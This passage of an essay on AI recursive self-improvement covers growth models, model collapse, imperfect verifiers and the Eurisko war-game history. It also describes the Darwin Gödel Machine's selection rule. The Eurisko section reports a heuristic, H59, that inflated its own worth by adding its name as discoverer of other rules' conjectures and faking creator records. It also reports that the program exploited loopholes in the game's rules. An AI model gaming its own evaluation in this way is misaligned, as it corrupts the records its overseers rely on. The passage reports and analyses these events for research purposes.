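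The second condition is that AI must come to need little enough computing power for a fixed stock of computers to cover more and more tasks. The slower of the two kinds of progress decides the outcome. Tadepalli drew values for his inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. The computing power needed to run AI was the only obstacle in 37% of draws, and the tasks left to people were the only obstacle in 7%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

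The 7% depends heavily on how Tadepalli estimates *h*. He ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. That length has been doubling about every four months, and by his estimate each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He fits the distribution of lengths to 96 software and research tasks from METR. But deciding what a laboratory should work on next may not be like a very long software task, and if it isn't, *h* could stop falling well above zero. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

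Anthropic's supposition that Claude *never* acquires research taste amounts to assuming that *h* stops falling. On that assumption, its evidence supports a large and perhaps long speedup, but not one that keeps compounding. The one exception would be if people could give less and less direction for each unit of progress, even to agents with no taste of their own. The company's evidence that each researcher now steers more work suggests such a trend, but it covers only a few years and can't show how far the trend will go. The essay's less conservative reading, in which taste is just another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then learn, would support lasting compounding much better.

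### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a threshold much like Burtsev's and try to put numbers into it. They work with elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to train a model of given ability halves. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* the capability of the AI. Holding the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

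$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} > 1$$

The numerator is the strength of the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms faster. The denominator reflects how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The fraction therefore has the same form as *χa*/*σ*. It contains no delay term, which agrees with Burtsev's result that delay does not change the threshold.

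In this rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which means about 15% more research for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added to engineers' speed by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold for self-sustaining feedback. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold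 figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. However, 9% is an average over the period, and they expect the latest points to have added more than the earliest. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

People appear in this model mainly as a fixed supply of labour. If agents can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack taste, more capable AI adds less and less, and the feedback weakens. The model does not separate the gain that AI offers from the fraction that gets through review, so the 9% combines *a* and *χ*. This makes the figure easier to estimate but harder to act on. A laboratory that fell short of 15% because its agents produced little of value would need better agents, but if useful work was piling up unread, it could cross the threshold with the same AI by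 changing how it reviews. A survey of how much engineers think they produce may not detect this second problem, since work that stalls later can still feel like output to the person who produced it.

### Progress in which direction

Most of these models represent progress as a single quantity. People can slow it, lose part of it or cap it, but they can't redirect it, because the definition of the quantity already fixes the direction. Burtsev's measure of capability, for example, is a weighted average over a set of research tasks, and somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights. Two laboratories could have the same closure, delay and rising curve while one bred agents that write code at low cost and the other bred agents that run careful experiments. Removing the people who choose the tasks and weights could therefore change what the loop produces without changing the curve.

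Cunningham and colleagues go furthest towards including direction. One version of their model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates. A loop could therefore improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while barely improving at those that are hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work, along with directed technical change, the economic study of why people improve some technologies and neglect others.

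The choice of direction may also affect whether gains compound. In Burtsev's model, hardness rises as a research paradigm nears its limit, which eventually pushes *R* below 1. A new architecture or training method can extend the limit, lower the hardness and restart the compounding, but the model does not explain where such ideas come from. If they come from people, one decision every few years to try a different approach could matter more than thousands of routine approvals. Anthropic is probably right that such ideas are rare, but in this model progress between them would depend on how far the last one had extended the limit.

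## Theory on whether improvement needs an outside standard

The growth models assume that a self-improvement loop can tell improvements from changes for the worse. In SICA, people wrote the formula that did this. A fully autonomous system would presumably have to do it without such help, and it is not clear that it could keep improving with only its own judgment as a standard. If it couldn't, that might seem to show that people must stay involved.

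That inference conflates autonomy with endogenisation, which Zenil (2026) separates in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. Autonomy rises as people do less of the work, while endogenisation rises as one model, or one family of related models, comes to produce everything in the loop, including the targets, the evaluator and the evidence. Zenil's concern arises when the loop becomes self-referential, "not when human supervision merely decreases".

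### Less human material, same standard

A game-playing program can learn without human examples and still depend on an outside standard. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and training on the results, without studying any human games. The rules of chess determined who won, regardless of the program's own estimate of its position. If those estimates had decided the results instead, training would not have corrected a version that overvalued knights.

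Proof checkers have the same effect in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. A model can write a million attempted proofs and train only on those that pass, regardless of how confident it was in the others.

Zenil tested what happens without an outside signal in a small experiment. He took 48 hidden rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, and had three loops guess each rule from the same first eight bits. Over 14 cycles, the first, a closed loop, used its current best guess to generate each new bit and then treated that bit as evidence. The second received a true bit from a random position. The third requested the true bit at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

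The closed loop predicted 53.8% of later bits correctly, barely better than chance, and found 1 of the 48 rules. The loop that received random true bits reached 99.0% and found 42 rules, and the loop that chose its own questions reached 100% and found all 48. Every loop was fully consistent with the evidence it had accepted, so a consistency check would not have revealed the closed loop's failure.

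The closed loop's failure is unsurprising, since only the other two loops received any true bits. Of those two, the loop that chose its own questions was more autonomous but no more endogenous. It improved faster, needing about 5 cycles on average to find a rule, against about 7 for the other.

A second model that replaces a human judge may share the first model's mistakes. Zenil measured how 26 language models from five families predict simple digit sequences, and isolated the part of their behaviour that no mixture of simple rules could explain. This part correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and at 0.29 between models of different families. He treats the finding as exploratory because he chose the test after an earlier one had found no family effect. If it holds up, a judge from another family would be more independent than one from the same family, but not fully independent.

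### Model collapse

When models train on their own output without an outside signal, the expected failure is model collapse, in which each generation is worse than the last. The cause is sampling. With unlimited samples, a successor that learned only to imitate its predecessor would be an exact copy, so the loop would neither improve nor decline. With a finite sample, some rare kinds of output never appear, and the successor doesn't learn to produce them. Let *V* be the probability that two random outputs differ in kind. If each generation learns from *N* samples of the previous one, then on average

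$$V_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Biologists use the same formula to describe how small populations lose genetic variants by chance.

Published results disagree about how much outside data prevents model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic (model-generated) data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for normally distributed data if each generation's output completely replaces the real data, and finds that keeping even 1% of real data changes this result. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of *synthetic* data can stop a model from getting better at generalising.

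Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) defines it as a model performing worse than the model that generated its data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model performing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could improve in every round and still count as collapsed by the second definition, so a self-improvement loop needs to avoid only the first kind of collapse.

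An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed that collapse follows whenever the share of outside signal in training falls towards zero, and that growing autonomy implies such a fall. The current version drops both claims. If *α* is the share of outside signal in a round, that round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − *α*. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of its original size, so it shrinks towards zero even though the share does too. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. Whether the gap closes therefore depends on the total correction over time. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which would overwhelm a fading correction unless the samples also grew.

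Popular accounts have drawn a stronger conclusion. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) cites Zenil's work and concludes that models need constant training on "external, human-generated data". But even the earlier version of Zenil's paper counted feedback from an environment, a simulator or a verifier as outside signal, so it does not imply that the data must come from humans.

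The collapse results also don't apply directly to SICA, which rewrote the code around its language models but did not change their weights. A closer parallel would be an agent that graded its own edits with a judge it could also rewrite.

### Imperfect verifiers

Experiments with filtered data suggest that an outside standard can be far from perfect and still be enough for improvement. The earlier version of Zenil's paper argued, by contrast, that self-play works only because a game's rules provide perfect feedback, which nobody can supply for open-ended work. In one such experiment, described in *Beyond Model Collapse*, a model learned arithmetic from 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had trained on, and still did worse than the generator. Performance rose when a verifier selected the examples. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means a perfect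 verifier, the new model overtook its generator at about 0.6.

An imperfect verifier does affect where the loop ends up. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, where a model is just a list of numbers, *θ*, that it estimates from data. The verifier has its own belief about the right numbers, *θ*<sub>c</sub>, and rejects synthetic data that lie too far from what this belief predicts. After *k* rounds of generating, filtering and retraining,

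$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here *ρ* is between 0 and 1, and the noise disappears if the number of verified samples keeps growing. The influence of the starting model, *θ*<sub>0</sub>, therefore fades with every round, while the verifier's belief keeps its full influence. If that belief is slightly wrong, the model improves for a while and then stalls or gets worse as it takes on the verifier's error. At least in this setting, the verifier's belief determines where the model ends up, and a stricter verifier only gets it there sooner.

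Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. It began with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a second network judged most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the judge had learned from those 60,000 images, so its filtering passed information from them to the drawing model. With judges that had seen fewer images, quality stopped improving early or declined. The theory assumes that there is one true answer to converge on, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may not have one.

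There is also evidence that a loop can improve for a time with an endogenous evaluator. *Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes questions and answers, keeps the answers that win a majority vote among its own attempts, trains on them and repeats. The model improved repeatedly at tasks such as multiplication. The vote probably works because attempts that get a multiplication problem right all give the same answer, while the errors vary, but it would confirm any mistake that the model makes most of the time. Zenil says that a counterexample to his thesis would need sustained, externally verified progress across changing domains, which is much harder to achieve than progress at multiplication.

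Zenil's broader thesis is that an intelligence explosion requires "symbolic model synthesis", meaning that the system builds explicit models of how things work and tests them. This is hard to refute, because he would count an ordinary neural network that learned to do this as performing symbolic model synthesis. His evidence is also limited. In a separate experiment without loops, he compared ways of predicting a sequence from its first 16 bits. Some methods could search ever longer programs for the rule behind the sequence, and the best of these reached 74.8% accuracy without new evidence, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network. But Zenil supplied the 11,250 candidate rules, which always included the right one. Weighting all compatible rules equally gave the best predictions, although his theory recommends favoring short programs.

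### Counting outside answers

A system that can rewrite its own improver might seem able to outgrow any dependence on outside help, since nothing in it has to stay fixed. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, examines this with computability theory, the study of which questions a program could answer given unlimited time. Let *A* stand for all the outside answers the system can consult, and let *D* be a task made up of yes-or-no questions. However often the system rewrites its solver, evaluator and improver, one fixed program with access to *A* could simulate the whole process step by step. Anything the system can decide, that program can decide too. If the system also consults another source *E*, such as a teacher, then

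$$D \le_T A \oplus E$$

which means that some program can decide *D* by consulting *A* and *E* together. Self-rewriting adds no term of its own to the right-hand side, so an honest account of what the system achieved has to list *E*. In the extreme case, an agent that merely forwards each question to *E* gains all of *E*'s abilities without a single change to its code. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Lu counts the agents' code and the archive as part of the system, and the language model's replies, the code repositories and the test feedback as outside resources.

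The theorem doesn't account for time or computing resources, so it doesn't limit practical improvement. A system could become a million times faster without becoming able to decide anything new in principle. The theorem also rarely constrains systems in practice. Consulting a language model, for example, doesn't enlarge the set of tasks that are solvable with unlimited time, because the model is itself a program. For real systems, the theorem is most useful as a rule for keeping track of outside help. Lu applies it to help from people or other sources, whether the system gets that help while being built, while learning or in use.

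In one of Lu's examples, a learner stops consulting its teacher early, but the teacher's answers still account for what it learns. The teacher applies a hidden rule to some of the last three binary digits of a number, answering 1 if an odd number of those digits are ones and 0 otherwise. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both a rule that uses the last two digits and a rule that uses only the first of the three. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule fits, and the learner can answer correctly for every number without consulting the teacher again. But it must already know that the rule is of this type, and Lu proves that no general method can extract that kind of guarantee from arbitrary program code.

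Lu says explicitly that none of this makes people indispensable. Human input is necessary if a person is the only source of some information the task requires, but "neither this premise nor universal human necessity follows from halting undecidability", the result that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose that a person privately picks one of two goals and that everything else the system can observe looks the same either way. The system can't work out the goal by computation, but one truthful message from the person would reveal it, and the system would need nothing more from them. If something else reveals the goal, even that message is unnecessary.

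### An external standard and a human one

A self-improvement loop can depend on an outside standard without depending on people, since the standard could be a measurement or the rules of a game. Human judgement is also not always an outside standard. A reviewer who approves an edit after reading only the agent's own summary of its test results is relying on the system's assessment of itself, so adding that reviewer does little to keep the loop from becoming self-referential.

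People can influence the result of a run even if they take no part in it. In chess, a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move but not in check gets only a draw. If the rules made this a win, AlphaZero would have learned to play many endgames differently. The people who settled that rule long ago helped define improvement for chess programs without reviewing any of the programs' games.

Proof checkers and measurements leave more of the direction of improvement undecided. A checker can show that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving. An instrument can measure how much charge a battery holds and how many years it lasts, but someone or something must decide how much of one to give up for the other. A loop could therefore get every fact from outside without human help and still take its direction from a person. If "better" means better as judged by the people who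 will use the battery, information about what they prefer has to originate with them, as it does with Lu's private goal, though the system might need it only once or find it in old sales records.

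## The case of Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

In 1981 and 1982 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national war-game tournament with fleets designed with the help of his program Eurisko. The program could compare two fleets by simulating a battle between them, so the game's rules gave it an outside standard, much as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Eurisko could also revise its own rules for designing fleets. But each morning Lenat read through the night's results and removed whatever he thought was wrong. People have long disputed whether Eurisko won the tournaments or Lenat won them with a useful tool, and they disagree largely about what his selection contributed.

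Eurisko became one of the best-known examples of a program that improved itself. In *EURISKO article obtained* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the record holder in "seed AI", his term for AI built to improve itself, although he had not yet seen its source code.

### Rules that could change rules

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program of Lenat's called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) tells its history from interviews with Lenat. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look for extreme examples". By combining and altering concepts, it arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were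 any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets, not numbers, and decided that the next program should find new heuristics for itself. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) recalls that Lenat expected heuristics to work for basically anything, not just mathematics.

The main account of how Eurisko worked is Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983). The program stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for energy guns, a weapon in the war game, had slots for the damage they did and for how often they turned up among other weapons. Its Worth slot, which held a number between 0 and 1000, started at 500 and fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. A separate slot, MyWorth, recorded how useful the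 unit had been to Eurisko's research. It dropped from 500 to 400 after the program spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could modify another. In one run, a heuristic for generalising anything with a good record selected a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic changed an "and" to an "or" in H12's conditions so that it would apply more often. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was never useful in any additional case. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. The program gave each new rule only some chance of being followed, tracked its performance, and eventually made two permanent.

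Lenat had also stored the program's main loop, which chose what to work on next, in a form that Eurisko could edit. Eurisko's attempts to edit it "always resulted in bugs", though some modern agents successfully edit the corresponding part of themselves.

A new heuristic, H59, quickly rose almost to the maximum Worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit the program's code, so they could also have edited any ordinary safeguard. Lenat finally had to protect another part of the system by writing a small body of code that the rest could not change, which in the terms used for later loops means he locked part of the evaluator.

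### The 1981 fleet

Trillion Credit Squadron is a war game set in the universe of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A fleet could have up to about 100 ships, and each ship involved some 50 choices about armour, engines, fuel, weapons and so on. According to collins355's *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, the organisers also capped the level of technology for 1981 and allowed each fleet 200 pilots. A fleet had to be able to jump between stars and collect fuel from gas giants.

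Lenat entered the game into Eurisko by hand as 146 units. The unit for energy guns dates from 4 June 1981, about a month before the tournament, which was held over the July 4 weekend in San Mateo, California. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Most of the other entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about twenty large ships made the best possible fleet.

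Eurisko then pitted fleets against each other in simulated battles that each took 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle it listed the differences between the winner and the loser and proposed several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. Its changes to the fleets were random at first. Before long it had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour, and it used these rules to limit which changes it tried next. So a better fleet also led to a better search for the next one, which makes the process a candidate for recursive self-improvement.

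According to Johnson, Eurisko took several weeks and about 10,000 battles to find the winning fleet. By the time Lenat wrote his paper, after the second tournament, the program had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, listed here with the roles players have since inferred for them.

| Class | Number | Tons | Apparent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship, cheaply built from a hollowed-out asteroid |
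| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker, to meet the refuelling rule |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a large gun that can destroy armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Carries a weapon that can hit very small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | "Lifeboat" that most ships cannot hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter of uncertain purpose |

In a typical match, the opponent's 20 ships sank about 15 of Lenat's 96 in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Lenat had 46. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents gave up within a round or two.

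The final was different because the opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large guns. Lenat told him that if the battle went badly, Lenat could leave a single unhittable ship in the line, withdraw the rest for repairs, and start again as often as he liked. The opponent had no such ship and nothing that could hit one, so he surrendered. The idea for this ship, the lifeboat, came from a simulated battle in which one tiny ship survived round after round after the rest of its fleet had gone. Lenat's description of that battle doesn't make clear whether he or the program first identified the ship as useful.

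Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real navies. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. The surviving list of the 1981 fleet shows no crew of 101, so Eurisko may have used this trick in 1982 instead.

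### The 1982 fleet

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time in the first year. By then, however, Eurisko already had general heuristics about the game. One was that the right choice was nearly always close to an extreme without quite reaching it, and the program used it to design a ship with almost no defences. Most of the 1982 fleet was fast and unarmoured, roughly the reverse of the 1981 fleet, and it also won. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he won again in 1983, and he did not enter.

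Lenat may have had more than a week's warning. His archived computer account contains a draft of rule changes, Housman (1982), *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, in a file dated 4 February 1982, five months before the second tournament. Housman proposed to drop the repair rules, limit the supply of missiles and let a lucky roll of the dice hit any ship. The draft does not show which changes the organisers adopted, though the ban on repairs matches what Lenat described. If Lenat read the file in February, he and Eurisko could have spent months preparing for similar rules.

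### Sixty per cent to Lenat

Lenat wrote in his paper that after about every 12 hours of computing, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones "he understood and liked". For this reason, he wrote, "the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO". He thought it more significant that "neither party could have won alone".

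According to Lenat, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and recognised the significance of most of them. Lenat recognised the significance of the rest. He also sometimes noticed flaws in the program's rules that would have "wasted inordinate amounts of time" before Eurisko corrected them.

By that account, part of Lenat's contribution was only speed, since Eurisko would eventually have caught the same flaws. But the tournament had a fixed date in July, and a design reached in September would have been too late. Lenat could therefore have been necessary for the win even if his pruning didn't change where the search would have ended up. People usually slow a loop down because it has to wait for their approval, whereas Lenat sped this one up. Eurisko didn't have to wait for him because it worked at night and he read the results in the morning.

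The rest of Lenat's contribution looks more like shaping. A good design that Eurisko undervalued might have disappeared for good if Lenat had not noticed it. By rewarding the rules he understood, he also favored rules that a person could follow, whatever their effect in battle. If he inspected once every 12 hours of computing, he made about 108 inspections in the 1,300 hours run over the two years. Between inspections, Eurisko could have run 24 to 360 battles on one machine. Lenat therefore made far fewer selections than the simulator, but he selected among rules, and a single bad rule could misdirect the search for hundreds of battles.

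It is unclear what the 60% covers. The figure comes straight after his description of the morning inspections, but he had also typed in the 146 units, chosen the starting fleet, told the program to work on games and played the matches. He says elsewhere in the paper that the program's method of learning from battles used no new techniques, and that its apparent power came from a well-chosen representation of the rules, which he had mostly chosen himself.

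The percentages are also hard to reconcile with Lenat's view that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. If he is right, both were necessary, but that does not imply a 60/40 split or any other. The figure is probably best read as his honest impression that he had done somewhat more than half the work.

### Program or simulator

Sceptics think that Lenat won the tournaments with a battle simulator. His opponents had pencils and calculators, while he could simulate thousands of fights and adjust his fleets according to the results. Several players make this argument in *Eurisko and TCS*, a long discussion on a Traveller forum. One of them, who had programmed part of the combat rules, argues that simulating battles quickly is enough to show the trends, without a program that optimises anything. Another thinks it more likely that Lenat had help from an enthusiastic gaming club than that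 he had built a real AI, but offers no evidence for the club.

Others in the discussion reply that a simulator is difficult to program because it has to decide which ships to send forward and which enemies to shoot at. This reply has some merit for the specialised ships, which are useless if they enter the battle at the wrong moment. But Lenat called most of the battles tactically trivial and said the design of the fleets decided them, which supports the sceptics.

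Defenders of Eurisko point to the two wins by a newcomer. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or watched anyone play it before the 1981 tournament, and there were no practice rounds. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so if every match had been a coin toss, the chance of winning both would have been 1 in 4,096. The fleets must have been better than most others. However, the wins are just as good evidence for Lenat and his simulator as for Eurisko, because we would expect a strong fleet either way. Lenat was also not much of a novice by July 1981, since he had translated the rulebooks into 146 units and spent weeks reading the results of simulated battles.

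The second win is better evidence of the program's contribution, because Eurisko could reuse its general heuristics under the new rules, while a simulator alone would have had to start again. But Lenat could reuse the heuristics too, since a person who has read that near-extreme designs tend to win can apply the idea to new rules without any program.

The runner-up of 1981 is the closest thing to a control in this story. Lenat reports that this player had a similar fleet, "though not so extreme", and as far as anyone has recorded, the player designed it without an AI program. So at least one person had worked out that many armoured ships with small weapons would beat a few giants. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's review of the evidence, judges that the runner-up would also have beaten all the conventional fleets. Lenat and Eurisko's advantage over this opponent was the lifeboat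 and the ship that could destroy one, and Lenat's explanation of the lifeboat ended the match.

Other people may have found the same design. There were three national tournaments in 1981, with no play-off between the winners, so Lenat's title of top-ranked player in the country rested on winning one of the three. Hobby Pages says that conventional fleets won the other two. But Housman wrote at the end of that year that the "Rocks", meaning ships built from asteroids, had won "tournaments", in the plural. If he was right, somebody else also won with rocks, and the central idea did not depend on Lenat or Eurisko. The two accounts conflict, and apparently nobody has found the designs of the other winning fleets.

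Players who have since studied the fleet don't consider it unbeatable. In the forum discussion, one experienced player says that it was good against fleets built around large guns, but that fighters and frigates could beat it under the same rules. This suggests that Eurisko found a design good enough for the opponents it met, who mostly brought the kinds of fleets that its starting fleet had prepared it for.

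### Attempts to repeat the result

A direct test would be to write the battle simulator, start from the same twenty giant ships and breed a fleet with a standard genetic algorithm, with no heuristics and no one pruning the results. Several people have suggested this. In the forum discussion, one player had written parts of a simulator but never got it to complete a round of combat, and another had assigned a similar program to a team of students, who found it too difficult. None of these efforts has produced a fleet to compare with Lenat's.

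Lenat did report a similar comparison from a different task. He had Eurisko simulate the evolution of animals, in which the fittest survived and had mutated offspring. Random mutations produced almost no progress, but mutations guided by heuristics produced rapid progress. For instance, the program learned that changing one trait tended to help only if another changed with it, so a single offspring might have thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears together. This counts against the view that heuristics added nothing to plain simulation. But Lenat gives no figures, and a fleet may be easier to improve by random changes than an animal.

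If a plain genetic algorithm reproduced the 1981 fleet, both Eurisko and Lenat would deserve less credit. The result would show that neither the program's heuristics nor Lenat's morning inspections were necessary, and most of the credit would go to the simulator and to his decision to use one. A failure would be harder to interpret, since it might only mean that the new simulator was poor.

### The dispute over AM

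Lenat's earlier program, AM, was the subject of a similar dispute. Ritchie and Hanna published a critique of it in 1984, and Lenat and Brown published their own reassessment the same year. In the Eurisko paper, Lenat had already changed his explanation of AM's success, and the change bears on how much credit for a discovery belongs to the person who sets up the search.

AM defined each mathematical concept with a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It found new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that everything in it is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a sensible definition of a list of lists. Most small changes to a program produce nonsense, but Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a Lisp definition often produce another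 piece of mathematics. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, which made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He gave part of the credit to John McCarthy and Alonzo Church, whose work Lisp is based on.

Lenat was not so lucky when he tried the same method on heuristics. Each heuristic consisted of two big blocks of code, some of them over a page long, and altering them gave terrible results time after time. Over about six years Lenat, and later Eurisko as well, divided the blocks into many small slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, a high proportion of the changes made sense again. Human selection had therefore occurred before there were any results to choose from, because Lenat's decisions about how to write heuristics down largely determined which new ones the program was likely to find. Inspecting its nightly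 output would not reveal this.

### The recovered code and the missing records

For forty years almost nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this, because he never published Eurisko's source code. When people asked him in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy. He died in 2023, and that November a programmer known as White_Flame searched the web for file names from Lenat's thesis and found Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a public archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's computer system. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept the files behind a password until Lenat's death. The files include code for AM and Eurisko, as well as material about Traveller.

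The reports that Eurisko's code has surfaced are correct. Another programmer has since got it running on a modern version of its original Lisp system, with almost no changes according to White_Flame. The instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO* explain how to load and start the program, but they don't mention a Traveller run or a fleet. So far the revival has shown that the recovered program works, which rules out the suspicion that there was never a program at all. It has not shown that the program can design a winning fleet without Lenat. This may also not be the version that played in the tournaments, because White_Flame thought only that the code might be complete, and Lenat had run the fleet designs on Xerox machines, not on the Stanford system that the archive preserves.

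Other records from the time are sparse. The game's magazine printed the 1981 fleet as the "most unique" entry. Munn, Clark and colleagues note in *HG Starships*, a 1995 exchange between players, that the magazine did not mention a computer. Pete, another contributor to *Eurisko and TCS*, has looked for the 1982 fleet without success, and Hobby Pages reports that its author could not find it either. The 1982 fleet would be especially useful for checking how much of its design followed from the previous year's heuristics.

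The tournaments are a single, unrepeated case, so they show only that a program and a person who pruned its rules about once a day could find designs that most human entrants had missed. Some of the program's rules were about its own rules. How much the pruning mattered is unknown, because nobody ran Eurisko without it. Testing this would require a copy of the program's memory from before one of Lenat's morning inspections and a list of what he then deleted or rewarded. One could restart the program from that copy without his changes, or with the same number of deletions made at random, and see whether it still arrived at ninety-six ships, and how much later.

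Eurisko kept records that would have helped establish who thought of what. Each unit had a slot called MyCreator, which named either the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had produced it. If the memory from July 1981 survived, those slots would show which design rules the program had written, but not which rules Lenat had deleted. The slots would also need some checking, because by Johnson's account the cheating heuristic had been entering its own name in MyCreator.

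## Experiments with selection rules written by people

Zhang and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a modern self-editing agent, with part of its selection procedure removed. Nobody ran a comparable test on Eurisko by removing Lenat's morning inspections. During a DGM run, a program selects agents by rules that people wrote beforehand, and no person approves edits or chooses among the agents.

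### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single coding agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the program draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others. An agent that solves a share *α* of its test problems and already has *n* working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

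An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. One factor in the weight favours high scorers, and the other, the novelty bonus, favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% starts with about ten times the weight of one that scores 20%, but once the stronger agent has ten working children and the weaker still has none, their weights are about equal. Zhang and colleagues fixed the formula, including the steepness of 10 and the midpoint of 0.5.

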